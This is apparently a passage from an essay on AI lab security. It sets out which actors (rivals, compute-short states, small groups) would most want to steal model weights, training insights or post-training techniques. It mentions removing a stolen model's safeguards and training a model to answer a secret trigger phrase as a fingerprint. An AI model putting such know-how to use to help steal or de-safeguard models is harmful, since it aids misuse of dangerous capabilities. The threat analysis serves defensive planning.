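| State short of compute, with skilled researchers | Weights of unreleased models that speed up research | Results of large runs, and training data | Methods that need more chips than it has |
| Small group | Weights of models with dangerous abilities | Cheap methods that add dangerous abilities to free models | Pretraining recipes |

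A near-equal rival has its own model and can use an overheard result almost at once. It would also find stolen weights awkward to sell, because, as Banerjee notes, a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, and so recognise it if someone else offered it to the public. A stolen idea is much harder to trace. But the rival can also hire the people who had the idea, so the leading lab may gain more from keeping its best researchers happy than from stopping them from talking to each other.

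By stealing the weights of an unreleased model, a state short of compute gets the results of a training run it might not have enough compute to do itself. It still needs chips to run the model, and could use it for fewer tasks than the original lab. If the model adds little to the research agents the state already has, insights that reduce the compute needed for its own training are a better target, especially results from large runs.

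A small group can do little with a recipe for training a frontier model. Such a group could get more from a finished model whose safeguards it had removed, or from cheap techniques that improve an open-weight model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out insights about post-training and inference for this reason.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that a lab might choose security level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. That could suit a lab most worried about a state or criminal group stealing a dangerous model. It would protect much less against a nearby competitor, which may only need to hear which experiment worked.
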